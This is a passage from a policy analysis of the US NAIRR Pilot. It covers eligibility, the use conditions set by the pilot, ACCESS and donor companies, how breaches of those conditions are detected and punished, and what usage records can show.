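Even if finalized, the proposed rule might add little to the pilot's own checks. The text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, defines a customer as whoever contracts with the provider to create or maintain an account. When a university or CloudBank signs that contract, the customer is American. The company could then satisfy the rule without verifying the identity of any student on the team.

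### Three cases

**A foreign doctoral student in the United States** is the clearest of the three cases. She works through a US university, so she is eligible under the programme's rule whatever her citizenship. Her supervisor lists her in the proposal and gives her access to the account. A restricted federal facility may turn her away, in which case the committee can match the project to another machine or the rest of the team can do that part of the work. Under the November export rule, she isn't a Chinese customer even if she is a Chinese citizen. The deemed-export rule matters only if the project involves controlled technology or code, and the pilot relies on her supervisor to declare that.

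Suppose a postdoctoral researcher at a US university moves to Toronto halfway through a project but keeps her job and works remotely. The newer wording of the rule seems to let her keep using the machines, because she still works through an organisation based in the United States. The older wording, which Microsoft repeats, seems to exclude her. If she were using the pilot's machines to teach a course, she would clearly have to stop.

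If she takes a job at a Canadian university and does the work there, she no longer qualifies under either wording, and the lead researcher ought to remove her. The company might see logins from Canada, but Canada is on Microsoft's list of permitted countries, and the account still belongs to an American team.

If she moves to a university in Beijing, her new employer will be a Chinese entity. Computing she uses on its behalf could then count toward the November threshold, if the rule covers the data centre at all, though one researcher's share would be tiny. Downloading controlled software in Beijing would be an export under the ordinary rules. She is less likely to need a licence to take a trained model with her, since BIS has removed the control category that the Biden administration created for some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

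The call admits start-ups "with federal grants" but doesn't specify when the grant must be active. On a strict reading, a company whose grant expires in month four of a twelve-month allocation should stop using the machines, while on a looser reading it needs the grant only when it applies. The looser reading seems closer to what the pilot does, since the application asks for grant details and the published instructions don't mention a later check. It is also more practical, because early-stage federal grants to small businesses often last a year or less, and the strict reading would make many start-ups lose access to the machines partway through a project.

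The start-up's eligibility would come up again if it applied for a second allocation. Until then, the agency that made the grant knows when it ended, but the company running the machines has no obvious reason to ask.

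## Use conditions: what users may do and which rules can be checked

Once a team has its account, the pilot and the machine's operator each have rules about how the team uses it. The pilot's rules cover whether the research involves AI, when it ends and whether the public gets the results. The companies' rules mostly protect their products and networks. The two sets overlap so little that a team can break a pilot rule without breaking any of the company's.

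### The programme's conditions

The pilot has six main conditions:

- The research must have an AI component.
- The team must use the allocation for the project that reviewers approved.
- The team must finish using the resource within twelve months.
- The results must be open and publishable.
- The principal investigator must send progress reports.
- The team should start promptly and use what it asked for.

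The AI condition covers both research on AI and research that "employs AI", according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, which reproduces much of the call for proposals. A biologist who runs an existing model on her images meets the condition, as does someone designing a new kind of model.

The rule that a team must keep to its approved project seems to come more from the review, where reviewers approve a particular plan, than from the text of the call. Neither Columbia's copy of the call nor ALCF's posted copy has a clause confining a team to its proposal or defining how far a project may change before it becomes a different one. Some change is desirable, since a team whose first method fails in month three shouldn't keep using GPU-hours on it.

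The time limit has loosened slightly. In Columbia's copy, teams are expected to complete their projects within twelve months, while Dahan and colleagues require only that teams finish using the resources by then, which leaves time to write up the work. Teams can also request an extension, though the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center says approval may depend on the project's scope and the machine's available capacity.

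The call states the openness rule less strictly than Dahan and colleagues do. It requires results to be "open and publishable" and expects teams to release all project products "to the extent possible", so a team could keep a medical model private because it might reveal details of the patients in its training data. Dahan and colleagues write that research products "must be made openly available", without that exception. The call probably governs, because its wording is fuller and theirs is one line on a slide.

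The second progress update now comes after six months instead of three, according to Columbia University. A twelve-month project therefore has no scheduled report between its midpoint and its end.

Prompt use is more of an expectation than a rule. Michael and Middelkoop tell applicants to submit only when they are ready to use the resource immediately. Other programmes take back unused allocations. At NERSC, a Department of Energy supercomputing centre, projects that fall behind on usage in the first three quarters of the year lose some of their time to other projects, as NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* explains. In the ACCESS programme, teams forfeit anything left unused when the allocation ends.

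### Does the ACCESS policy reach company machines?

ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) explicitly permits only "work consistent with the stated allocation request goals" and with the conditions of the approved project. The copies of the pilot's call have no such explicit clause. Users accept the ACCESS policy when they create an ACCESS ID and again every twelve months. The policy also bans use for financial gain and makes principal investigators responsible for the people they add.

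Whether the ACCESS policy binds a NAIRR user depends on how she reaches the machine. The policy covers ACCESS's own services and any resources "associated with an ACCESS allocation", and a NAIRR allocation is a separate award. Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *PSC NAIRR FAQ* describes the two kinds of allocation as running in parallel, and tells applicants to log in to the pilot's request system with an ORCID iD, a researcher identifier that doesn't depend on ACCESS. A team that receives GPU-hours from Voltage Park or tokens from OpenAI through the pilot, and never needs an ACCESS ID, doesn't seem to be bound by the policy.

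CloudBank is a harder case. It relies on the ACCESS login, so a NAIRR user there has accepted the policy and uses an ACCESS service every time she signs in. The account rules, such as keeping her affiliation up to date and not sharing passwords, therefore apply to her.

The clause about approved work less clearly applies to the user, because it refers to "your approved ACCESS project" and she has a NAIRR project. ACCESS could argue that this part of the policy covers providers' resources "including" those it allocates, which suggests that it covers others too. The user could respond that the policy's opening limits its scope to ACCESS allocations. ACCESS probably meant to cover her, but the text is unclear, and one sentence in the pilot's own award terms could fix that.

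For CloudBank users, the policy may also turn some company rules into ACCESS rules. Users agree to follow the terms of third-party applications they reach through ACCESS and its providers. If Azure counts as such an application, a user who breaks Microsoft's terms also breaks the ACCESS policy.

### What the companies forbid

Microsoft's acceptable-use policy for its online services, which include Azure, applies to the customer and to anyone who gets access through the customer. It bans illegal use, attempts to gain unauthorised access, spam, malware, cryptocurrency mining, scraping data from the service, reverse engineering and using a service "to replicate product functionality". None of the bans concerns the purpose of a research project or the publication of its results.

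Companies that sell access to models also restrict what customers do with the text they get back. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as quoted in May 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, bar customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. Customers also may not reverse engineer the service or support anyone else's attempt to do either. Anthropic's 2026 terms for schools and a 2024 copy of its terms contain the same restriction on competing models, so the company has kept it throughout the pilot.

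Terms can differ even within one cloud account. Microsoft publishes separate conditions for models by Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Customers may not use these models' output as synthetic training data for models with "substantially similar functionality". A team could apparently use the generated pictures to train a program that sorts images, but not another image generator.

Terms also change while projects are running. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* lists four revisions to its terms on responsible use of AI services between May and November 2026. The May revision added language on automated classifiers, programs that flag certain uses. In June Microsoft reworded the acceptable-use policy "for clarity" and added terms on excessive use. It also replaced a long list of conditions for individual models with a pointer to a separate documentation page. Most of these changes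 look minor, but a team that read the terms when it applied may be working under different ones by the time it finishes. Public facilities can change their terms too. FABRIC, an NSF-funded network testbed in the pilot, reserves the right to do so at any time.

### Conflicts with open research

The clause on competing models is the most likely to hinder open research. Suppose one of the climate researchers to whom Anthropic offered access uses Claude to write 100,000 questions and answers about flood protection. She trains a small model on them, then releases both the model and the questions. This is close to ideal for the pilot, whose focus areas include open-source models and datasets.

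If Anthropic's commercial terms apply to her, the outcome depends on what "competing" means. A broad reading would count her small flood-protection model as a competitor because both it and Claude answer questions about floods, while a narrow reading would not, because hardly anyone would choose between them. The narrow reading seems more sensible for this model, but it would be much harder to defend if she had trained a general chatbot.

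Releasing the questions is also a problem because anyone could use them to train a rival to Claude. Publishing a dataset for everyone seems too remote to count as supporting a particular rival's attempt, though a cautious university lawyer might not want to test this. The researcher can ask Anthropic for approval, or she can withhold the dataset and rely on the words "to the extent possible" in the call. If she withholds it, a company's contract limits how much the public can see of a publicly supported project.

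Security research can conflict with a different clause. The pilot's example uses include testing existing models "for capabilities, security, and trust". A standard test is to try to make a model ignore its hidden instructions, which Microsoft calls metaprompts. Microsoft's policy bans "intentionally evading or disrupting" restrictions in metaprompts as a form of unauthorised access or disruption. A researcher with permission for the test could argue that her access is authorised, but she would be wise to get that permission in writing. The ban on reverse engineering could cause similar difficulties for people studying how a closed model works.

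The ban on replicating product functionality probably targets customers who copy a particular Microsoft service, so it likely matters less than its wording suggests. Read literally, it could stop a team from using Azure's GPUs to build an open speech-recognition tool, because Microsoft sells its own. But Microsoft offers those GPUs to the pilot for training AI models, and its catalogue already covers most common uses of such models, so a literal reading would rule out much of what the company invited researchers to do.

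All of these conflicts are between written terms. None of the companies appears to have published a case in which it accused a pilot project of breaking them.

### Commercial results and other rules that vary by machine

The NAIRR Pilot leaves providers to fill in some of its rules. In its instructions for the first call, it advised researchers who expected to produce commercially valuable intellectual property to work directly with providers that could accommodate it. Columbia's copy of the later call doesn't repeat this advice but keeps the requirement for open results, so the question of how to handle such intellectual property remains.

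The openness rule allows some commercial use. A start-up can file for a patent on a new drug-screening method and then publish it, but keeping the method secret would break the rule even if the provider agreed. Providers could settle many cases between these two in their own way, such as how long a team may delay publication while it files.

A start-up would face different rules on different machines. ACCESS doesn't support proprietary or confidential work, and its ban on financial gain could create legal risk for a start-up. Commercial clouds don't generally prohibit customers from making money. If the matching committee moves a project to a less crowded machine, the move might also change which commercial uses the team can pursue.

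Rules on sensitive data also vary by resource, because the NAIRR Pilot leaves privacy and security capabilities to each one. A hospital's records might be acceptable on one machine but not on another.

### What would reveal a breach

Some conditions are much easier to check than others. Billing data would show that a team is still using a machine in month thirteen, but someone would have to look at the team's programs and data to find out whether it is working on the approved project. The table sorts the main conditions by the evidence that would expose a breach.

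| Condition | Whose rule | What would reveal a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish within twelve months | Pilot | Billing data | Few, since the dates are exact |
| Prompt use | Pilot | Billing data | Spending isn't proof of useful work |
| Progress reports | Pilot | The pilot's own files | A missing report is obvious, a misleading one isn't |
| AI component | Pilot | A look at the workload | Other science uses the same GPUs |
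| Approved project only | Pilot; ACCESS for its own allocations | A look at the workload, compared with the proposal | Research plans change for good reasons |
| Open results | Pilot | The final publication, or its absence | Papers come late and can leave things out |
| No cryptocurrency mining | Microsoft | A look at the workload or network traffic | The bill can resemble one for AI training |
| No evasion of hidden instructions | Microsoft | The prompts | An approved security test looks the same |
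| No competing models | Anthropic | The publication, if it names the training data | Nothing in practice if the team stays quiet |
| No financial gain | ACCESS | Usually nothing in practice | A product may appear years later, or never |

Billing data is useful for checking time and spending, but it is poor evidence of purpose because very different programs can produce the same bill. A cryptocurrency miner or a chemist simulating molecules without AI can keep a GPU as busy as someone training a model. Mining could therefore satisfy Microsoft's preference for fully busy GPUs.

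What a company would have to do to inspect a workload depends on the kind of resource. A company that sells model access processes every prompt on its own systems, so it can screen prompts automatically. On a rented machine, the team installs its own software and data, and the company would have to look inside the machine to identify the work. Customers pay partly for the assurance that the company won't do this casually, and a hospital that lends patient records would insist on that assurance.

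Publications have a different weakness because the team writes them. They can show that a team did what it promised but rarely that it did nothing else. They also tend to appear long after the account has closed. If a team doesn't publish at all, the pilot can see this from its own files but can't easily tell whether the team is hiding a valuable result or got a dull one.

### A medical project that drifts

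Suppose the pilot gives a university team 40,000 A100 GPU-hours on Azure to fine-tune an existing model (train it further on specialised data) so that it detects disease in medical images. The team finishes the model in month eleven with 10,000 GPU-hours left, and a doctoral student uses them to train a general language model from scratch.

This is a substantial amount of computing. An A100 has a top speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second, so at 40 per cent efficiency the remaining hours provide about 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token of text for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The student could therefore train a model with 6 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens:

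6 × (6 × 10^9) × (1.25 × 10^11) = 4.5 × 10^21

On 64 GPUs the run would take about six and a half days. It would produce a working general language model, though one far weaker than the leading commercial models.

Microsoft would see the same account running the same kind of machine at nearly full load. The new training text would be about 500 gigabytes, at roughly four bytes per token. That is small for an imaging project, since one sample request in Michael and Middelkoop's slides is for 40 terabytes of storage. An engineer might notice one long run instead of many short ones, but medical projects have long runs too. Microsoft also has little reason to investigate, because training a language model on rented GPUs doesn't seem to break its terms.

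If the team had reached Azure through CloudBank, the broker would see the award being spent at a plausible rate, and using up the last of it just before it expired would look like good planning. CloudBank discourages GPU-heavy work, so it might question a project of this size, but it would have done so at the start.

The pilot would have the proposal and the updates from months one and six, all of which the team wrote before the student's run. The final report could describe the medical model accurately and leave out the language model. Total use would match the allocation exactly. If a later paper reported that the medical work used 30,000 GPU-hours, a careful reader could ask about the other 10,000, but failed runs and debugging often explain gaps of that size.

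The principal investigator is best placed to notice if leftover hours go to other work, because she knows that the medical model is finished and can ask why the account is still busy. Under the ACCESS allocation policies, principal investigators are also expected to know the direction of a project's computing. But she may have approved the other work herself. The time limit encourages this, because the team loses any unused hours at the end of month twelve.

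Whether the student broke a rule is also debatable. Her work has an AI component and falls within the twelve months. ALCF's copy of the 2024 call listed "open-source foundation models for specific applications" as a focus area (foundation models are large models that others can adapt to many tasks). By September 2025 the list had changed to open-source tools, models, datasets and methods, with no mention of specific applications. The pilot might well have approved a general language model if she had asked.

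But she didn't ask, and the reviewers had approved 40,000 hours for a different calculation. This was probably a breach, because otherwise the detailed estimates the pilot requires would mean very little. It would not be a breach if the team needed the language model for the medical work, for example to write reports on the images. So even an inspector who saw the student's code would have to read the proposal and ask the team what the model was for.

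If the student publishes the language model and thanks the pilot for the computing, she meets the openness rule, but anyone can compare the model with the project's abstract on the pilot's website and see the mismatch. If she keeps the model to herself, she breaks the openness rule as well, and probably nobody outside the team finds out.

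## Enforcement: who can detect, decide and punish

Suppose someone does find out about the student's language model. An engineer at Microsoft might wonder why the job is running for so long, or a colleague of the student might complain to the university. Neither Microsoft nor the university could handle the case alone.

Enforcing a rule takes four powers: observing how a team uses the machine, judging whether that use breaks a rule, stopping the team's access, and imposing a penalty that outlasts the project. On an NSF-funded supercomputer, the centre that runs the machine has the first three powers and NSF has the fourth. On a company's machine, more organisations share the powers, and it is unclear who holds some of them.

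### Who holds which power

The table covers NAIRR projects that run on a company's machines, and includes CloudBank for projects that go through it. "Nothing public" means that no public document appears to grant the power.

| | Observe use | Judge a breach | Stop access | Lasting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Project reports, under the pilot's call | Breaches of its grants, under award terms; nothing public for NAIRR allocations | Ending CloudBank's funding, under award terms; nothing public for donated machines | Suspension or debarment, under federal debarment rules |
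| Allocations team | Usage reports, under the pilot's governance structure | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public |
| CloudBank | Spending, under its NSF award | Nothing public, beyond comparing spending with the award | Suspension, under the ACCESS policy if it covers NAIRR users | Nothing public |
| Cloud or model company | Metering, and screening of prompts to its models, under its service terms | Breaches of its own terms | Suspension, under its service terms | Refusing future accounts, under ordinary contract law |
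| User's university | Questioning its own people, under employment and student rules | Breaches of its own rules and of its grants | Ordering its people to stop; closing the account only if it holds the contract | Discipline, up to dismissal or expulsion |
| NSF's inspector general | NSF's records, and outsiders' records by subpoena, under the Inspector General Act | Findings of fact, under the same Act | None, but it can ask NSF to act | None; NSF decides |

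Debarment shuts a person or organisation out of federal grants and contracts across the whole government for a fixed period. A suspension has the same effect while an investigation continues.

The allocations team's enforcement role is the least documented, even though the team holds the proposal that would show whether a project has drifted from its stated purpose. The NAIRR Pilot governance page doesn't make anyone responsible for handling breaches. The team could presumably turn down a researcher's next request, and it could ask a company to close her account. Microsoft would probably agree, since it offered the credits as a favour to the programme, but no public document requires it to.

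ACCESS has clearer rules. Its policy lets "access-granting organizations", the principal investigator and the resource providers "regulate, suspend or terminate" a user's access, and users agree in advance to comply. ACCESS also requires principal investigators to check that nobody on their team is under a federal research-security ban. These rules would fill several blanks in the table, but it is unclear whether they cover NAIRR allocations.

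The inspector general's subpoena power seems to be the only one in the table that could make an unwilling company hand over its records. The office is unlikely to issue a subpoena unless it already suspects something serious.

### The chain of agreements

Most of these powers have their legal basis in NSF's agreement with the donor, the donor's agreement with the user, and NSF's agreement with the university.

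No agreement between NSF and a NAIRR donor appears to be public. The closest public document is NSF's *Memorandum of Intent* (2026), a blank template for any kind of partnership. The memorandum "is not legally enforceable", doesn't commit either side to provide money, resources or services, and lets either side leave with 90 days' notice. If the two sides disagree, their representatives write down the problem and pass it to more senior officials.

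The template dates from April 2026, more than two years after the first donors joined, so those donors must have signed something else, if they signed anything. It leaves the details of joint projects to separate written plans, which could contain firmer promises. Still, the template suggests that NSF is willing to enter non-binding partnerships.

Without the donor agreements, outsiders can't tell:

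- whether a company must keep usage records, and for how long
- whether NSF may see those records
- whether a company must report a team it suspects, or warn the programme before suspending one
- whether NSF can tell a company to close an account
- whether the pilot's rules or the company's terms prevail when they conflict.

Someone could request the agreements from NSF under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the template, NSF might have to disclose what partners share because of the Act. The companies could object to the release of commercially sensitive parts.

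The donor's agreement with the user consists of the company's service terms, and NSF isn't a party to them. Those terms give the company no reason to enforce the pilot's conditions unless they refer to those conditions, and Microsoft's acceptable-use policy doesn't.

NSF has a much stronger agreement with the university, but it covers grants. An award binds the university to its proposal, its budget and NSF's general conditions. If a researcher doesn't file the reports her grant requires, NSF holds up her pending proposals. NSF can also get money back. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Case Closeout Memorandum* (2025) describes a case in which a university and a principal investigator failed to disclose foreign appointments and funding in grant proposals, and the university returned more than $347,000.

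An allocation of donated computing includes no NSF money, so the university would have nothing to return. The student's leftover 10,000 GPU-hours might be worth $20,000 at $2 an hour, but they came from Microsoft, which had already given them away. NSF's leverage over her supervisor therefore depends partly on who funds the rest of the research. If the supervisor has an NSF grant, NSF can raise the matter with the university that holds it, but it has much less leverage if a private foundation funds the laboratory.

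The user agreement for Anton, a supercomputer built to simulate molecules, shows how a programme could close this gap. D. E. Shaw Research, a private company, built Anton, and Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) gave outside scientists access to one of the machines. The agreement, in a copy posted by Law Insider, lets CMU cut off anyone who violates "the parameters of the applicable Anton allocation award". CMU could therefore enforce the terms of the award as well as its own rules. It could also end access if its agreement with D. E. Shaw Research ended, so these users depended on the company too.

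### Who can hold a donor to its pledge?

Probably nobody can enforce a company's promise to donate computing, at least while it is only a pledge, because US courts generally don't enforce promises to make gifts. The main exception protects someone who reasonably relied on the promise and suffered a loss as a result.

The wording of the pledges varies. Microsoft "has offered" its credits, while NSF announced that Voltage Park "will provide" one million GPU-hours. Despite the firmer wording, Voltage Park has no legal duty to deliver any of those hours if its agreement resembles NSF's template.

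NSF could try to argue that it relied on a pledge. For example, if NVIDIA had never supplied the DGX Cloud machines, NSF would have wasted some of its grant for supporting their users. But suing a donor would probably discourage others from donating. NSF is also trying to make the pilot a permanent programme, which gives it a strong reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

A research team has a better case once it has an allocation, because it can then show a definite loss. For example, a laboratory might hire a postdoctoral researcher to use a twelve-month award, and the company might close the account in month four. However, cloud companies' service terms usually limit what customers can claim, and the team may not have a contract with the company if CloudBank or the university opened the account.

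In practice, a donor that fails to deliver risks mainly embarrassment, and only if someone notices. NSF doesn't appear to have said publicly whether any of the three paused companies still owed computing.

### The bitcoin case

The clearest precedent for a user misusing research computing comes from public machines. NSF OIG's March 2014 semiannual report described a researcher who had mined bitcoin on NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities. Mining earns new bitcoins but takes a great deal of computation.

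The office's undated *Closeout Memorandum* explains how the centres caught him. One weekend, staff at one centre noticed that his account had an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection and looked into whether someone had stolen the account. The researcher told them he had started the processes for his research, but the processes were mining bitcoin.

The centre then alerted the other NSF supercomputing centres, and a second one found he had been mining there too, from his home and office computers in another state. Both centres stopped his jobs and froze his accounts and those of his whole research group. His university investigated and found he had used its machines to mine Litecoin, another digital currency.

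The researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of computing to produce about 78 bitcoins, worth between $8,000 and $10,000 according to the March 2014 report. He claimed that he had been testing the machines, but neither university had authorised any tests. Both universities reported that he might have tried to hide his activity, including by reaching one of the supercomputers through a mirror site in Europe.

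The lasting penalty took much longer than the freeze. By March 2014 the researcher had lost access to all NSF-funded supercomputers, and NSF had suspended him from receiving funding from any federal agency. In September 2014, NSF OIG reported that it hadn't found enough evidence of criminal intent. It recommended that NSF debar him for three years, recover the cost of the computing, and treat the bitcoins as income from a federal project.

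NSF proposed debarring the researcher but settled for community service and a voluntary exclusion, in which he agreed to stay out of federal programmes. Nobody prosecuted him. The *Closeout Memorandum* doesn't mention repayment, so it is unclear whether NSF recovered the money or the bitcoins.

If he had mined on a donated cloud account, an open connection to Europe would probably have stood out less than on a research supercomputer, because many businesses on a commercial cloud serve customers abroad. Microsoft might still have caught him, since it bans mining and cloud companies have their own reasons to look for it. It could then have closed the account for breaking its terms without telling anyone. The NSF centres warned each other, but no public document requires a company to warn the pilot or a rival company that also hosts the user's work.

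The inspector general would also have had a harder case if a company had donated the computing. In 2014, the office could put a price on the public's loss because NSF had paid for the supercomputers. When donated credits are misused, the company bears the loss, so recovering costs would make little sense, though the office could still argue that the researcher had deceived a federal programme. If CloudBank had bought the computing with NSF's money, the case would be much more like the 2014 one.

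### What NSF and its inspector general can do now

Some breaches do not justify debarment. NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report* (2005) describes a senior employee whom the office wanted NSF to debar for three years after a felony conviction. NSF declined because the government's debarment rules exist to protect federal interests, not to punish. On that reasoning, the student with the language model is unlikely to be debarred, particularly if she admits what she did. Debarment would be more appropriate for a researcher who lied on several applications.

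NSF still imposes lasting penalties. NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) mentions a three-year debarment for a firefighter who gave NSF forged documents, and a three-year ban from US Antarctic facilities for a researcher who had harassed a graduate student. A similar ban would suit the pilot because it would keep a violator away from the resource without affecting their grants. But NSF could bar the violator only from future NAIRR allocations, so they could still open an ordinary Azure account.

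The inspector general can also look for breaches without waiting for a complaint. In its March 2014 report, the office described a review of NSF scholarship awards that led it to investigate a Maryland community college. The college had paid ineligible students, and it returned $47,970 and started monitoring eligibility. A similar review of the pilot could compare team lists with employment records and check whether start-ups' grants are still running.

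However, the office has stopped advising NSF on sanctions because of staffing, according to the law firm Cohen Seglias' *After Misconduct, Debar, Retrain*. The article deals with research misconduct such as plagiarism, so the change may not affect a case like the bitcoin one. A lawyer quoted in it expects less transparency but similar outcomes, since NSF always made the final decision.

There doesn't seem to be a public case of anyone penalising a team for misusing a NAIRR allocation. This is weak evidence that users behave well, because the pilot is less than three years old and a company that suspends an account has no reason to announce it. The NAIRR Pilot help desk has categories for research support, office hours and speaker requests, but none for reporting misuse. Staff may have settled some cases by email.

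### What the operations centre can and can't do

The new NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run under a five-year award, might be a natural body to fill these gaps. NSF's call for bids lists "establishing appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources" among the center's duties, which covers nearly everyone in the table.

The centre will find it harder to enforce a requirement than to write one. It won't run the machines researchers use, so it can't stop a job. It also won't run the competitions that select and fund resources, so it can't award contracts to providers that comply or withdraw them from those that don't.

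The centre will have the most power over users, because it will run the new portal where they request resources. The call lists "user access controls" among the portal's features. The centre could refuse a request from someone who ignored a security requirement. Public computing centres would probably follow its rules, since NSF can write the same rules into their awards.

By contrast, if the centre required donor companies to keep detailed logs for three years and one refused, NSF would have to decide whether to turn down free computing over the logs. Under the call, the centre is to "regularly engage" with companies' representatives, which is much weaker oversight than inspecting them.

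The call sets these milestones, counted from the start of the award:

| Time | What the centre must do |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Submit an execution plan for the first two years, with plans for operations, stakeholders, communications and the portal |
| 6 months | Submit an updated plan for collecting metrics and outcomes |
| 12 months | Take over the pilot's website, and submit a plan for handling allocations and user support |
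| 24 months | Finish taking over the pilot's operations where appropriate, and undergo an NSF performance review |

If the award began in September 2026, when NSF announced it, the execution plan is due around December 2026 and the allocation plan around September 2027. None of the milestones mentions security requirements, although the operations plan could include them. The call's suggested metrics include numbers of users, patents and start-ups, but not breaches or suspensions. The centre can add its own metrics, and a count of suspended accounts would be easy to collect if the companies agreed to report them.

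NSF has far more control over the centre than over the donors. It can withhold continued funding if the centre misses its milestones, and its review after two years will influence the budget for the remaining three years. Because UC San Diego's roles overlap, it will write security requirements for its own supercomputers and for CloudBank.

### The task force's plan and the CREATE AI Act

In its January 2023 report, the NAIRR Task Force recommended a stronger arrangement than the pilot has, with a single operating entity running the resource day to day under NSF oversight. Like the operations centre, the entity would have left most of the machines to other providers. But the task force expected federal agencies to choose those providers through funding competitions. A company that takes federal money has to accept the conditions attached, so the government could have required logs, reports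 and cooperation with investigations.

The task force recommended a "zero-trust" design, in which the system checks each request for access instead of trusting anyone who has already logged in. It also recommended the Five Safes, a framework that statistical agencies use for confidential data. Under this framework, staff ask whether the project, people, setting, data and outputs are each safe.

An output check might have caught the student. A model with 6 billion parameters takes up about 12 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a reviewer checking the files the team took off the machine could have asked about it. But such checks are slow and mainly suit sensitive data, and the task force planned separate open and secure zones. A medical project with patient records might have faced a check, but most other projects probably wouldn't have.

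The House version of the CREATE AI Act, H.R. 2385, would put the NAIRR into law and have NSF hold a competition to choose a non-governmental entity to operate it. The Lobby News' *H.R. 2385*, which summarises the bill as introduced, says the entity would have to set minimum security requirements for everyone who interacts with the NAIRR. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2385 (119th) Bill Overview* also lists eligibility rules for US-based institutions and requirements on privacy, ethics and research integrity. The amended text from the House Science Committee (2026) adds a definition of "foreign country of concern", taken from an existing research-security law.

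The Senate bill, S. 4441, instead makes a programme management office responsible for research security, according to BillTrack50. This could affect enforcement because a government office can more easily work with the inspector general and propose a debarment, while an operating entity is closer to the users and providers.

Neither approach would necessarily give anyone more power over donors. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR* reports that under the House bill, the NAIRR would rely on donations from federal agencies and industry instead of new appropriations. The programme would have a legal duty to set security requirements, but it would still depend on companies that could leave if they disliked those requirements.

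The House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB2385* showed no vote by the full House, and the Senate bill had not advanced since its referral to committee in April. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 if this Congress doesn't pass them. Members have introduced versions since July 2023, so they will probably try again.

### Do more parties make enforcement stronger?

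The argument against split authority is that different organizations hold the information about misuse and the power to act on it. In the student's case, Microsoft can close her account but doesn't have her proposal, the allocations team has the proposal but can't close the account, and the university could discipline her but may not hear of the problem. Each can reasonably assume that the others are monitoring her use.

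The argument for dividing enforcement is that someone breaking the rules has to get past the company, the broker, the university and the principal investigator. Any of them can stop a project for their own reasons, without the others' permission. If NSF ran every machine itself, one inattentive office could miss every violation.

The bitcoin case gives this reply some support. The miner used machines at three institutions, and if only one had been watching and had missed him, he could have carried on. But only one noticed the mining unprompted, and the other two found it after hearing about it, so the warning mattered at least as much as the number of watchers.

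A rough calculation shows when extra watchers help. Suppose each of three parties has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a breach. If they look at different evidence and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one notices is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

If all three depend on the company's usage figures, they will tend to miss the same breaches, and the chance of detection stays close to 30 per cent. If a breach shows up only when someone compares the workload with the proposal, the company must notice something odd and the allocations team must then follow it up. If each step has a 30 per cent chance of happening, the chance of detection falls to 9 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the ranking doesn't depend on them much.

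Having several parties involved probably improves enforcement against cryptocurrency mining, stolen accounts and attacks on other computers, because anyone who sees these can recognise them as wrong and nearly every party's rules forbid them. Having several parties helps much less when a project drifts from its proposal or a start-up's grant has expired, because no single party both sees the facts and is responsible for the rule.

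Each additional party that can stop a project also adds a chance of stopping it by mistake. If four parties each have a 2 per cent chance of wrongly cutting off a legitimate team, the team faces a risk of nearly 8 per cent. Security researchers would face a higher risk, since their tests can look like attacks. The ACCESS policy doesn't describe an appeal. If a company suspends an account under its own terms, the pilot may only be able to find the team another machine.

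Moving all the powers to one body would be difficult while companies own the machines, but a duty to share information would be much easier. A short clause in each donor agreement could require the company to tell the allocations team when it suspends a project, and to answer questions about a project's use. The allocations team could send each company the approved abstract and end date. The company would still decide what to do on its own machines, but it would know what the reviewers had approved.

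## Usage records: what is measured and what is lost

If donors had to answer the allocations team's questions about a project, they would rely on their usage records, which providers keep mainly to bill customers and manage their machines. These records show little about a project's purpose and are often poor evidence of how much arithmetic the machines did.

### Four quantities

"Usage" can mean any of four amounts:

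- **Allocated:** what the pilot awarded to the project.
- **Billed:** what the provider charged against the award.
- **Computed:** the operations the chips actually performed.
- **Computed for the stated purpose:** the part of those operations that served the project the reviewers approved.

In the example of the medical project on Azure, the pilot allocated 40,000 A100 GPU-hours, Microsoft billed all of them, and the student's language model used 10,000. Suppose the team also left its GPUs idle for 4,000 of the other 30,000 hours. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed while working, they performed about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, of which about 1.2 × 10^22 went to the medical model. Someone who had only the bill and assumed the same 40 per cent would estimate 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP and attribute all of it to the medical model, about 50 per cent more than it actually used.

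### From the machine to NSF

ACCESS, which shares many public machines with the pilot, has the best-documented reporting chain. According to its *Privacy Policy* (2025), resource providers collect usage information first and may keep their own copy. ACCESS takes a subset for accounting and reporting, shares it with funding agencies and publishes most of it. It doesn't collect or read users' research data, so nobody further along the chain can check what a job was working on.

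ACCESS notifies providers of new allocations through a messaging system described in its *AMIE Documentation*. The provider sets up the accounts and later sends usage figures through a separate interface. *AMIE and Usage Reporting v1* requires the provider to build the software for this. ACCESS staff check manually that a new provider can process the messages and report usage, but the published instructions don't describe anyone later comparing the reported figures with the machine's own logs.

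In the NAIRR pilot, the allocations group coordinates usage reporting, and the operations teams report metrics to NSF. The published figures are much coarser. One chart in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) sorts projects into bins by GPU-hours, with 266 supported by agencies, 172 by industry, and some by both. Another shows allocations by field of science in "A100 GPU hours equiv". Both charts appear to show the amounts awarded, which may exceed what teams used.

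Antypas also reported that 80 per cent of partner resources were "engaged and being utilized". This is a share of resources, not of computing, so a donor whose machines one team used for a week could count as much as one that had delivered its whole pledge.

### Jobs, bills and tokens

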